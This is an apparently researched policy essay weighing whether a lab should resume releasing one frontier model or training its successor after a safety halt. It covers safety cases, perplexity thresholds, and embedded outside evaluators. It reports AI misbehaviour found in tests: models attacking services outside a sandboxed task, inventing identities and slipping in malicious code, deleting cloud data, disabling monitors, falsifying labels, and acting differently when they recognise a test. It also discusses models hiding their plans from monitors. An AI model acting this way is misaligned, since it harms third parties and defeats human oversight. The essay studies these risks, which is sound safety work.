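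A better answer is that the release-first order fixes only the sequence, so Larkfield could hold Alder back until its classifiers were ready and delay training Birch until after Alder's release. Since classifiers are separate programs, Larkfield could improve them without training a stronger model. Even thezvi, who is sceptical of Amodei's optimism, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The drawback is that Birch's training would be delayed by work on classifiers that may have nothing to do with the dangers of training it.

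Larkfield could also avoid some of that wait by giving Alder to a small group first. Anthropic did this with Mythos before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with what *AI #172* called strong safeguards. The November pause applied to "general release", in the words Johnson quotes, so it did not necessarily rule out giving the models to partners.

This reply works well for computer security. Larkfield can check who the partners are, limit what they do and watch them closely, so it can rely less on automatic filters. The partners get their head start, and when they repair widely used software, people who have never used Alder benefit too. But checking the partners does not prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions, which Johnson reports worried Anthropic as well as misuse. Alder could still attack the wrong network when used by a bank's security team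 with good intentions.

The other arguments for release support limited release much less strongly. Most people still go without the model, and the public learns about it mainly from Larkfield and the partners it has picked. Access also stays concentrated, which was supposed to be a reason for release, because only a few favoured companies share Larkfield's advantage. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would be better at finding faults and informing the public, but they would be harder to vet than a dozen security teams, and small organisations without security staff might still get nothing directly.

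Much therefore depends on whether access widens. Anthropic later offered Mythos-class models to the public, but a limited release does not guarantee a public one. Larkfield could commit to a test that its filters must pass before it widens access to Alder, and have an outsider judge the result. Without such a commitment, it could keep Alder for itself and its partners indefinitely and still describe the model as released.

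## The case for resuming training while release stays frozen

The simplest reason to resume training before release is that only Larkfield's own staff and agents can misuse Alder while it stays inside the company. Criminals can't probe it without an account, and rivals can't train their own models on its answers. Hardly anyone has defended training first as a way to end a halt, but OpenAI's safety policy has a similar order, since a dangerous capability usually blocks a model's release before it blocks further training.

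OpenAI's own test results show why release is the harder step. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber work, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this big improvement, Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers and account monitoring, but a freeze on release stops criminals from trying at all.

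Training also requires less trust in the model. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. Once a model has customers and wider access, the company depends more on the model behaving well. Larkfield could therefore start training Birch before knowing whether it is trustworthy, as long as the sandbox contains it. But sandboxes do fail, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside a test.

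### The order in OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI capability that could cause severe harm: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. For example, a model is High for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

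Before OpenAI deploys a model rated High, it requires safeguards that work well enough to make the risk of severe harm acceptably small. During development, it requires only security controls, which protect the model from intruders and dishonest staff. OpenAI can therefore keep training a High model if its security is good enough, but can't release the model until it has those safeguards.

At the Critical capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, "irrespective of deployment plans". In April 2025 it had not yet worked out those safeguards, so it committed to "halt further development" until it had.

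| Model's level | Needed for release | Needed for training | What can reopen first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High, biological and chemical | Safeguards against misuse; security controls | Security controls | Training |
| High, cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse; security controls | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Training |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | Security controls | Either |
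| Critical, any area | Safeguards for release as well as for development | A halt until OpenAI has set standards, then safeguards throughout development | Usually training, because release needs more |

The order in the table applies to a single model, but Larkfield has two. Suppose Alder is High and Larkfield expects Birch to be Critical. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during development also covers models forecast to reach Critical, so under the same rules Larkfield could not start training Birch without them. Alder would need only the High safeguards, and Larkfield might finish those first. It would then release Alder before training Birch. OpenAI's thresholds favour training first only when a company does not expect its next model to be much more dangerous than the one waiting for release.

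The thresholds also leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in August, 11 days after warning that Astra might be Critical, it still described the revision as future work.

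Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar sequence. If testing showed that a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic would begin adding security protections before rolling it out, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Because the test was run on an existing model, it could delay the model's release but not stop its training. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In November 2026 it raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, as Mathur reported.

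In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, though the company said it was still working towards full safety cases. Both companies now put more conditions on training than they did in 2025, which reduces the advantage over release that the High threshold alone would give training.

### Repairing Alder and training Birch

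Suppose Larkfield finds that Alder often goes beyond what a user has authorised. While all training is halted, the company can monitor Alder or take away some of its tools, but it can't fix the underlying fault. Some training therefore has to resume before Larkfield can release a repaired Alder.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with the model for long tasks that it withdrew from its staff in 2026. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, monitored whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. This is a good example of a company finding and fixing a fault internally. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changing the model and how much from closer monitoring.

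OpenAI's tests of Astra look like stronger evidence for repair, but they can also be read as evidence for training a new model. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added bait, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and OpenAI reported that Astra never did. But Sol and Astra are different models, so this does not show that OpenAI repaired either of them. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol. Someone who wants to train Birch could argue that training a new model fixed the problem, and that Larkfield should stop patching Alder and build its successor.

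I don't think that works, because successors can also get worse. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest than the model before it. Larkfield won't know whether Birch behaves better than Alder until it has trained Birch, and by then it will have taken the risk the training limit was supposed to prevent.

Repairing Alder doesn't require Birch in any case. Larkfield needs a training run on Alder, the model waiting to be released, and a much larger run on Birch wouldn't fix it. The hardest case is a fault that comes from pretraining. OpenAI partly credits changes at that stage for Astra's better behaviour, and Anthropic is revising its pretraining data to improve alignment. If Alder's data caused its fault, Larkfield might have to pretrain a replacement from scratch. That would be expensive, and the company would be tempted to make the replacement bigger, but a model of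 Alder's size would be enough.

A training limit could therefore exempt repairs to Alder but still apply to Birch. Larkfield could cap the computing power for each repair and test Alder's dangerous capabilities before and after. OpenAI already applies its framework to updates that cause unexpectedly large jumps in capability. If a repair made Alder much better at hacking, Larkfield would have to treat the result as a new model, even if the repair was only meant to make Alder more obedient.

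Retraining could also hide the fault by teaching Alder to stop mentioning its plans while still carrying them out. OpenAI points out that monitors catch cheating more easily when a model writes down its intention to cheat. Larkfield would need to test the repaired model on situations kept out of the retraining, and to check what Alder does as well as what it writes.

Safety research supports training first in much the same limited way. Researchers need access to current models because older tests miss new kinds of failure, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks. They can study Alder while it stays unreleased. Some failures may appear only in stronger models, and researchers can't find those by studying Alder. That is a reason to train a model slightly stronger than Alder and stop to examine it, but Birch is supposed to be a much bigger step.

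### Keeping a lead while the safeguards catch up

The usual argument for a run like Birch is competition. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He is defending AI development in general and does not propose a long freeze on release. Applied to Larkfield, his argument would favor continuing to train so that the company still has a leading model when its safeguards are ready, since waiting until then to start Birch could leave it months behind. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic warned investors of this risk in its prospectus, which said that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

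How much this matters depends on who else has stopped. thezvi reads Amodei as objecting to a pause by Anthropic or by American companies while China carries on. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that there are ways to manage the danger. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. If a halt bound all of Larkfield's serious rivals and someone could verify their compliance, the company would lose little by leaving Birch until later.

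Training without releasing also preserves only part of a lead. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for about four months, apparently without stopping training. Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. Larkfield's engineers would keep learning during a freeze, but customers would see only its old models, and competitors could overtake those. A government that mainly wants its country to have the strongest model, released or not, might accept this more easily than Larkfield's investors would.

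A rival's release could also end the freeze early. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model with weaker ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Under a similar rule, Larkfield could keep Alder ready and respond quickly to a careless competitor. But the public would then get less protection because of another company's decision.

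Continued training also makes it harder to prepare safeguards during the freeze. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways round its filters. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of having an internal method that could find at least as many weaknesses in its filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the bounty's participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

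In November Anthropic still judged that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. The two judgements are compatible, since finding weaknesses is only part of fixing them and the company's filters cover other dangers too. But Larkfield could easily end up in the same position, because by the time its filters were good enough for Alder, Birch might be finished and need better ones. If Larkfield always waited until it could release its newest model, the freeze could go on indefinitely. It can avoid this by releasing Alder as soon as Alder's safeguards are ready, whatever stage Birch has reached.

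### Theft of withheld weights

A freeze on release does not prevent theft. Someone who stole Birch's weights could use the model as freely as if Larkfield had published them. The best reason for keeping models internal was that few people were authorised to use them, but after a theft that limit would no longer offer much protection.

Alder's weights are on Larkfield's computers whichever step comes first, so the risk of their theft gives little reason to prefer either order. Birch's weights, however, will exist only if Larkfield trains it. Each further training run during the release freeze adds another model worth stealing, probably a stronger one. And because nobody outside Larkfield has used these models, hospitals and banks would have had no chance to prepare for an attacker who had one. If Larkfield had released Alder and left Birch untrained, a thief could take only a model that defenders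 already knew.

The best evidence that companies take the risk of model theft seriously is that Anthropic delayed pretraining because of it. The company told investors about the delay even though it had a commercial incentive to say its security was fine. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also ruled out any credible concern about an incident. So the delay is evidence that Anthropic thought its security was too weak for the next model, not that anyone had stolen the current one.

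Other developers may have similar weaknesses. According to Mathur, Amodei said that the 18,000 security issues Anthropic had fixed were typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many could have helped someone reach the weights. The flaws that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI matter mostly because they could have helped a model escape or avoid monitoring. Still, a company that has trouble containing its own models may also have trouble stopping a foreign intelligence service from breaking in.

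### Restricted clusters

Larkfield could answer the theft objection by training Birch on computers that very few people and programs can reach. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic has begun to require such restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own where it can, which gives attackers fewer ways in through a supplier.

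OpenAI rebuilt its research systems mainly to keep models from getting out. It runs the models in sandboxes inside virtual machines, which separate each job from the computer underneath, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The same barriers should make it harder for an intruder to copy the weights. For High models, OpenAI also requires that staff have access only to what their jobs need, that several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, and that outside auditors check the controls regularly.

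The deployment freeze makes Birch's weights easier to secure. A model with millions of users has to run on many machines, and its weights have to be on all of them. Larkfield could keep Birch in a single cluster until release. This advantage would shrink if Larkfield let thousands of employees and agents use Birch for everyday work, because it would then need to connect the model to many more of its systems.

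Restricted clusters reduce the risk of theft but don't eliminate it. A trusted employee with access could still steal the weights, and if Larkfield rents its computers, it also has to trust the cloud company's staff. A thief might instead steal only the methods used to train Birch, which would help a rival build its own version. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect such methods, so that work is evidently unfinished.

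The secure clusters are also a reason to resume training only once they have been built. Larkfield should finish the cluster for Birch, pay outside security specialists to try to steal a dummy set of weights from it, and start training Birch only if they fail. Larkfield could repair Alder first, because the repairs need less computing power and would not produce a much more dangerous model to protect. It could run them in a small secure cluster while it was still building the one for Birch.

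## The case for testing each step separately instead of fixing an order

Another view is that Larkfield should reopen release and training separately, each when the evidence about it is good enough, without choosing an order in advance. The arguments for releasing first and for training first both depend on one step being generally safer, and on this view neither is. If the evidence for releasing Alder is ready in March and the evidence for training Birch is ready in June, release comes first. But if Alder has a fault that takes a year to fix and the secure cluster for Birch is ready sooner, training comes first.

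OpenAI and Anthropic already restart work roughly like this, but outsiders rarely learn what evidence would have been enough. To make a safety case, the company would have to write that down. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that each case covers deployment in a given context. An argument that Alder is safe in a sealed cluster does little to show that it is safe when a million customers use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, including fine-tuning. Larkfield would therefore need one case to retrain Alder and another to sell it.

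Separate tests have precedents. OpenAI's original 2023 framework had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must delay deployment, development or both until certain protections are in place. Such commitments set conditions for these steps without fixing their order.

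### What each case would have to show

Birch doesn't exist yet, so Larkfield can't base a safety case for training it on evidence that the model behaves well. It has to show that the training environment would stay secure even if Birch turned out badly, and that staff would notice in time to stop.

OpenAI's September guidelines give an idea of the evidence. According to The Indian Express, they recommend that developers use checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through a run, to attack their own sandboxes. Developers should also keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can edit later. A live monitor should alert someone on call and pause the run automatically before it does harm. Developers should track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which this blocks the run, presumably because such a model might behave well only during tests. The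 programs that score the model should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its plans.

Checkpoints exist only once a run has begun, so Larkfield couldn't finish its case beforehand. It would need to write a first version at the start and update it as Birch became more capable. The guidelines don't cover pretraining, where the case might be mostly about theft of the weights, since weight security was one of Anthropic's two reasons for delaying its own pretraining.

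OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before. Someone certifying a new aircraft can draw on decades of data about how similar aircraft fail, while Larkfield has only Alder to draw on, which may not be very similar to the system it is assessing.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has already roughly outlined what to test for internal use. It has agreed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage the model to work covertly against its developer, that strong tests do not provoke it to do so, that models have not tried this during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Larkfield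 could gather evidence for the third claim only after its staff had started using Alder. It would have to start with a few people and little access, then expand both, as OpenAI did when it restored its model for long tasks.

The case for release has to address misuse by customers as well as the model's own behavior. Larkfield would need working filters, a way to withdraw Alder, and an estimate of how much harm a customer could do without the filters. Karnofsky suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could run in principle. In one, the model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. This test is expensive, but Larkfield could often skip it because failure on cheaper tests should be strong evidence that the model would fail this one too.

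### Capability thresholds and perplexity

Someone also has to decide when a more capable model needs a new safety case. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on capability thresholds and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

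They favour measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it eight days earlier. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A lower value means the model predicts the text better.

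The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 45%. Skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged during this seemingly small change.

A major advantage of using perplexity for a training limit is that a developer can measure it during pretraining. Larkfield could stop training Birch as the score approached the threshold. With most other tests, Larkfield would learn what Birch could do only after building it.

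Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models get close to it, smaller improvements will mean bigger jumps in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would not mark equal steps in capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

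Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, which is the most serious weakness of using perplexity to enforce a halt. Larkfield might therefore use RL to make Alder much better at hacking while barely changing its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would control Birch's pretraining but miss most of what came afterwards.

Such a limit might also favour one order unintentionally. Pachocki's limits apply to development, so if Alder is below the first limit and Birch would cross it, Larkfield could sell Alder at once while Birch waited for better monitoring. That would put release first, although neither Pachocki nor Altman argues for that order.

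The proposal is still an outline. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) gives one example of a milestone that would let developers pass a limit: a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

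### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023) described an earlier scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development. That developer notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and each resumes only when it reaches certain safety thresholds.

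This rule sets a condition for resuming but no date or sequence. It fits well with separate safety cases, since a company could meet the condition for one activity and not for another. The scheme was not written for the choice between training and release, however, so applying it there extends its purpose. The important difference from OpenAI's practice is that one company's bad result also stops its rivals. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that it had paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Under coordinated pausing it would have known, at least if the other laboratories kept to the agreement.

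The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor, or law. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a particular obstacle to the voluntary versions, because rivals that jointly agree to stop work can look like a cartel. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, where they could agree on common conditions.

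### Who can see each step and who can stop it

Anyone can see a release, and a large pretraining run is hard to hide completely because the chips need big buildings and a lot of electricity. But an inspector who saw that Larkfield's data centre was busy might not know whether the chips were training Birch or serving Alder's customers. Smaller runs are even harder to spot, and the public learned of OpenAI's October restart only from OpenAI.

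Internal use involves no launch, so only insiders can see it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the US government to get more visibility into automated AI research. They also call for faster work on verification technology that would let parties who don't trust each other make agreements. Both recommendations suggest that the present tools are inadequate.

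Existing legal powers mostly concern release. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. The Act's reach over a model that never leaves its developer is less clear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company follows EU and Californian rules, covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model evades human oversight. The EU does learn of some accidents inside companies. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which adds that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

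California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't license training runs or releases. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September relies on self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* explains.

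Suppose a regulator can forbid Larkfield to release models but has no power over training. It can keep Alder off the market indefinitely, but Larkfield can start training Birch immediately. This resembles the training-first order, except that the regulator has set no condition for the restart and couldn't stop Birch's training if the run went wrong. It would first examine Birch when Larkfield applied to sell it, perhaps after months of internal use. The regulator couldn't carry out the release-first order either, because it couldn't stop Larkfield from training Birch once Alder was on sale.

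The regulator could try to extend its power by refusing to consider Birch for release unless Larkfield had submitted a safety case before training it. That might work on a company that needs to sell Birch, but it would not work on one that mainly wants Birch to write the code for its next model.

The proposals for new federal powers differ on this point. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require the most capable models to be tested by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It also said that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a deadline would let developers release a model if CAISI didn't finish in time, so CAISI's staffing would limit how strong the test could be.

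Anthropic went further that month with its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. By 30 November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial release if the risk was unacceptable, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to him. Any block would be subject to a defined administrative process. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that state agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. His proposal also includes a waiting period before a powerful new model helps build its successors.

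Of these proposals, only Amodei's would let an authority reopen release and training in either order, or judge each step separately. Someone would still have to decide which companies and models the authority covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the large developers themselves. They point out that a rule triggered by the computing power used in training can soon go out of date, and that a model's abilities depend increasingly on the software around it and the computing power used to run it. An authority over the whole company would also suit separate safety cases, because it could ask what Larkfield was doing with Alder before Alder became a product.

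Congress may not pass any of this soon. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. He thinks it is probably possible to get the 60 votes a bill needs in the Senate, but overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures with support in both parties. One would require companies to secure their model weights against theft before they go on training more powerful models, which would place a legal condition on training but not on release.

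### Companies that judge their own cases

Without such a law, the company that writes a safety case also decides whether to accept it. OpenAI says only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its own Safety Advisory Group. Altman wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models and how to attack their safety cases by the time the models are first used, which would be too late for a training run.

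Independent audits of the documents might not be enough. thezvi supports them but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that companies couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic has already shown that it will, if necessary, write one document for the law and a different one "for real". His example is the compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law alongside its own scaling policy.

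Another problem with separate tests is that a company under pressure can pass them one at a time. Imagine that Larkfield's board accepts the case for training Birch in March because the model will stay in a sealed cluster. In May it accepts the case for internal use because staff are supervised and the training money is already spent. In July a rival releases something better, and Birch's filters look just about good enough for customers. Each decision is defensible, but the board has ended the halt without ever considering it as a whole. OpenAI has faced this kind of pressure. Tighter security had caused it "significant costs and delays to frontier research" by August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

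One advantage of a fixed order is that outsiders can easily notice when a company breaks it. Separate safety cases could provide some of that protection if Larkfield published its criteria before it knew the results. Each case should also list what else is running and lapse when another step reopens, because a monitoring team big enough to watch Birch in training may be too small once it also has to watch a million customers using Alder.

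### What embedded evaluators have seen

The main answer to the objection that developers assess their own work is to place outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence from the company, access that extends to how the company trained its models, and freedom to publish.

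At Anthropic, only METR had reached the highest level of access by mid-October. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. SecureBio, by contrast, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports.

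Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Six people could probably still check one safety case for one training run, a much smaller job than auditing everything Anthropic does.

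OpenAI has offered less, although Altman promised in September to match Anthropic. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't make public its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

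thezvi welcomes the pilots but says that the access is "nothing like employee level". The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired said that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

The pilots rightly concentrate on training and internal use, the two steps that outsiders can't otherwise see, and METR's project is close to an independent check on a single training case. But both companies chose their own evaluators, and neither has said that an evaluator could stop a run. If METR concluded that Larkfield's case for Birch was weak, it could publish a report, but Larkfield could still continue training.

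## What each order teaches about safety

The order in which Larkfield lifts the halt affects what evidence it can gather for whoever judges its next step. The four most important questions are whether people can misuse the model, whether the model acts against its instructions, whether the safeguards work, and whether a stronger model will behave the same way.

| Question | What releasing Alder would teach | What training Birch would teach |
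| --- | --- | --- |
| Can people misuse the model? | A lot about Alder, at the price of some real misuse | Very little, because Birch has no outside users |
| Does it act against instructions? | How Alder behaves in ordinary work | How Birch behaves in training tasks |
| Do the safeguards work? | Whether filters, account checks and withdrawal work | Whether sandboxes, monitors and weight security work |
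| Will a stronger model behave the same way? | Only indirect evidence | Direct evidence, once Birch exists |

A year of trouble-free sales would be little evidence that Birch's sandbox holds, because Alder's customers would never put it under pressure.

Before it lifts either limit, Larkfield can also learn a lot about Alder from laboratory tests and its own staff's use of the model. So the value of release as a source of evidence depends on what more Larkfield would learn from customers' use.

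### How much a clean record proves

Suppose Larkfield has run Alder on 100,000 internal tasks and found no serious failures. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the tasks are independent and Alder fails each one with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

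For Larkfield the bound is 3 in 100,000. If customers give Alder 300 million tasks after release, that rate would mean 9,000 serious failures. Alder may fail much less often, or never, but Larkfield can't tell from 100,000 tasks.

The calculation also assumes that Larkfield noticed every failure. If its monitors catch only half of them, there could be 18,000 failures rather than 9,000. If they catch one in ten, there could be 90,000. If Alder can do something harmful that the monitors never catch, a clean record puts no limit on how often it happens.

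Repetition also weakens the record. If the 100,000 tasks are 1,000 different jobs, each run 100 times with small variations that succeed or fail together, then n is only 1,000 and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000.

A limited release to trusted partners would help. If they completed a million tasks without a failure, checked just as carefully, the bound would fall to 3 in a million, or 900 failures in 300 million tasks. If Alder's real failure rate were 3 in 100,000, Larkfield would expect to see about 30 failures among the partners' tasks and could withdraw the model before everyone had it. This is a reasonable way to find failures that do limited damage, but not failures that could each be a catastrophe, because Larkfield would have to wait for one to happen.

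The bound doesn't apply to hostile users. Larkfield's staff gave Alder ordinary work, but a criminal looks for the rare request that makes it fail. Once he finds one, he can reuse it and share it, so the failures are no longer rare or independent. The bound also doesn't apply to Birch, a different model with its own failure rate. Alder's clean record is relevant to Birch only if Larkfield has a separate reason to think the two behave alike.

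### OpenAI's tests of Sol and Astra

Astra's result on the bait test, which Sol failed, is a real example of a result with no failures. The test's tasks came from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. As bait, OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby services. One planted service was a registry of software packages with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Breaking in was about as hard as some of the easier ExploitGym challenges, so a model stuck on its assigned task had an easier but forbidden alternative.

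According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol attacked the planted services in 55.4% of cases at the highest reasoning setting, slightly below the 56% that OpenAI first announced. Astra attacked in none and solved 1.3% of the assigned challenges legitimately. When OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test later in September, Sol attacked in 59.6% of cases and Astra again in none. Neither model had the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have.

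The gap between the models is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra's zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Zero attacks in 300 runs, for example, would still be compatible with an attack rate of 1%. On 9 September OpenAI cautioned that the test covers only two planted services during unusually hard challenges, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. OpenAI also said it had not built training environments to imitate the test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

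The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in a similar situation, giving it difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge. For example, it invented identities to deceive developers and made useful contributions to an open-source project so that its malicious code would be accepted later. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so nobody was harmed. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number of runs with malicious actions fell to 2 in 500.

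Astra's behaviour therefore depended heavily on how clearly someone had drawn the boundary. Customers often won't draw it clearly, and a developer writing tests can't anticipate every way they will be vague. This is a good reason to expect release to reveal failures that laboratory tests miss.

To test the models on something closer to ordinary work, OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. Sol and Astra each wrote the next turn of every task while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

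Astra did better overall, though the monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials. At Astra's rate, 300 million tasks would produce about 188,000 serious flags. This figure is only an illustration, because a flag is a monitor's judgement and OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks do not directly measure safety among customers.

### Tests that models recognise

Astra may have behaved well in some of these tests because it recognised them. Apollo Research tested a near-final version and found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had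 only three days to run them.

AISI had the opposite worry about its own result, that Astra might have attacked outside targets only when it correctly concluded that they were fake. Astra often considered whether the hacking environment was simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only fake targets knowingly, the 60 bad runs would be weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI was still investigating this possibility when OpenAI published the results.

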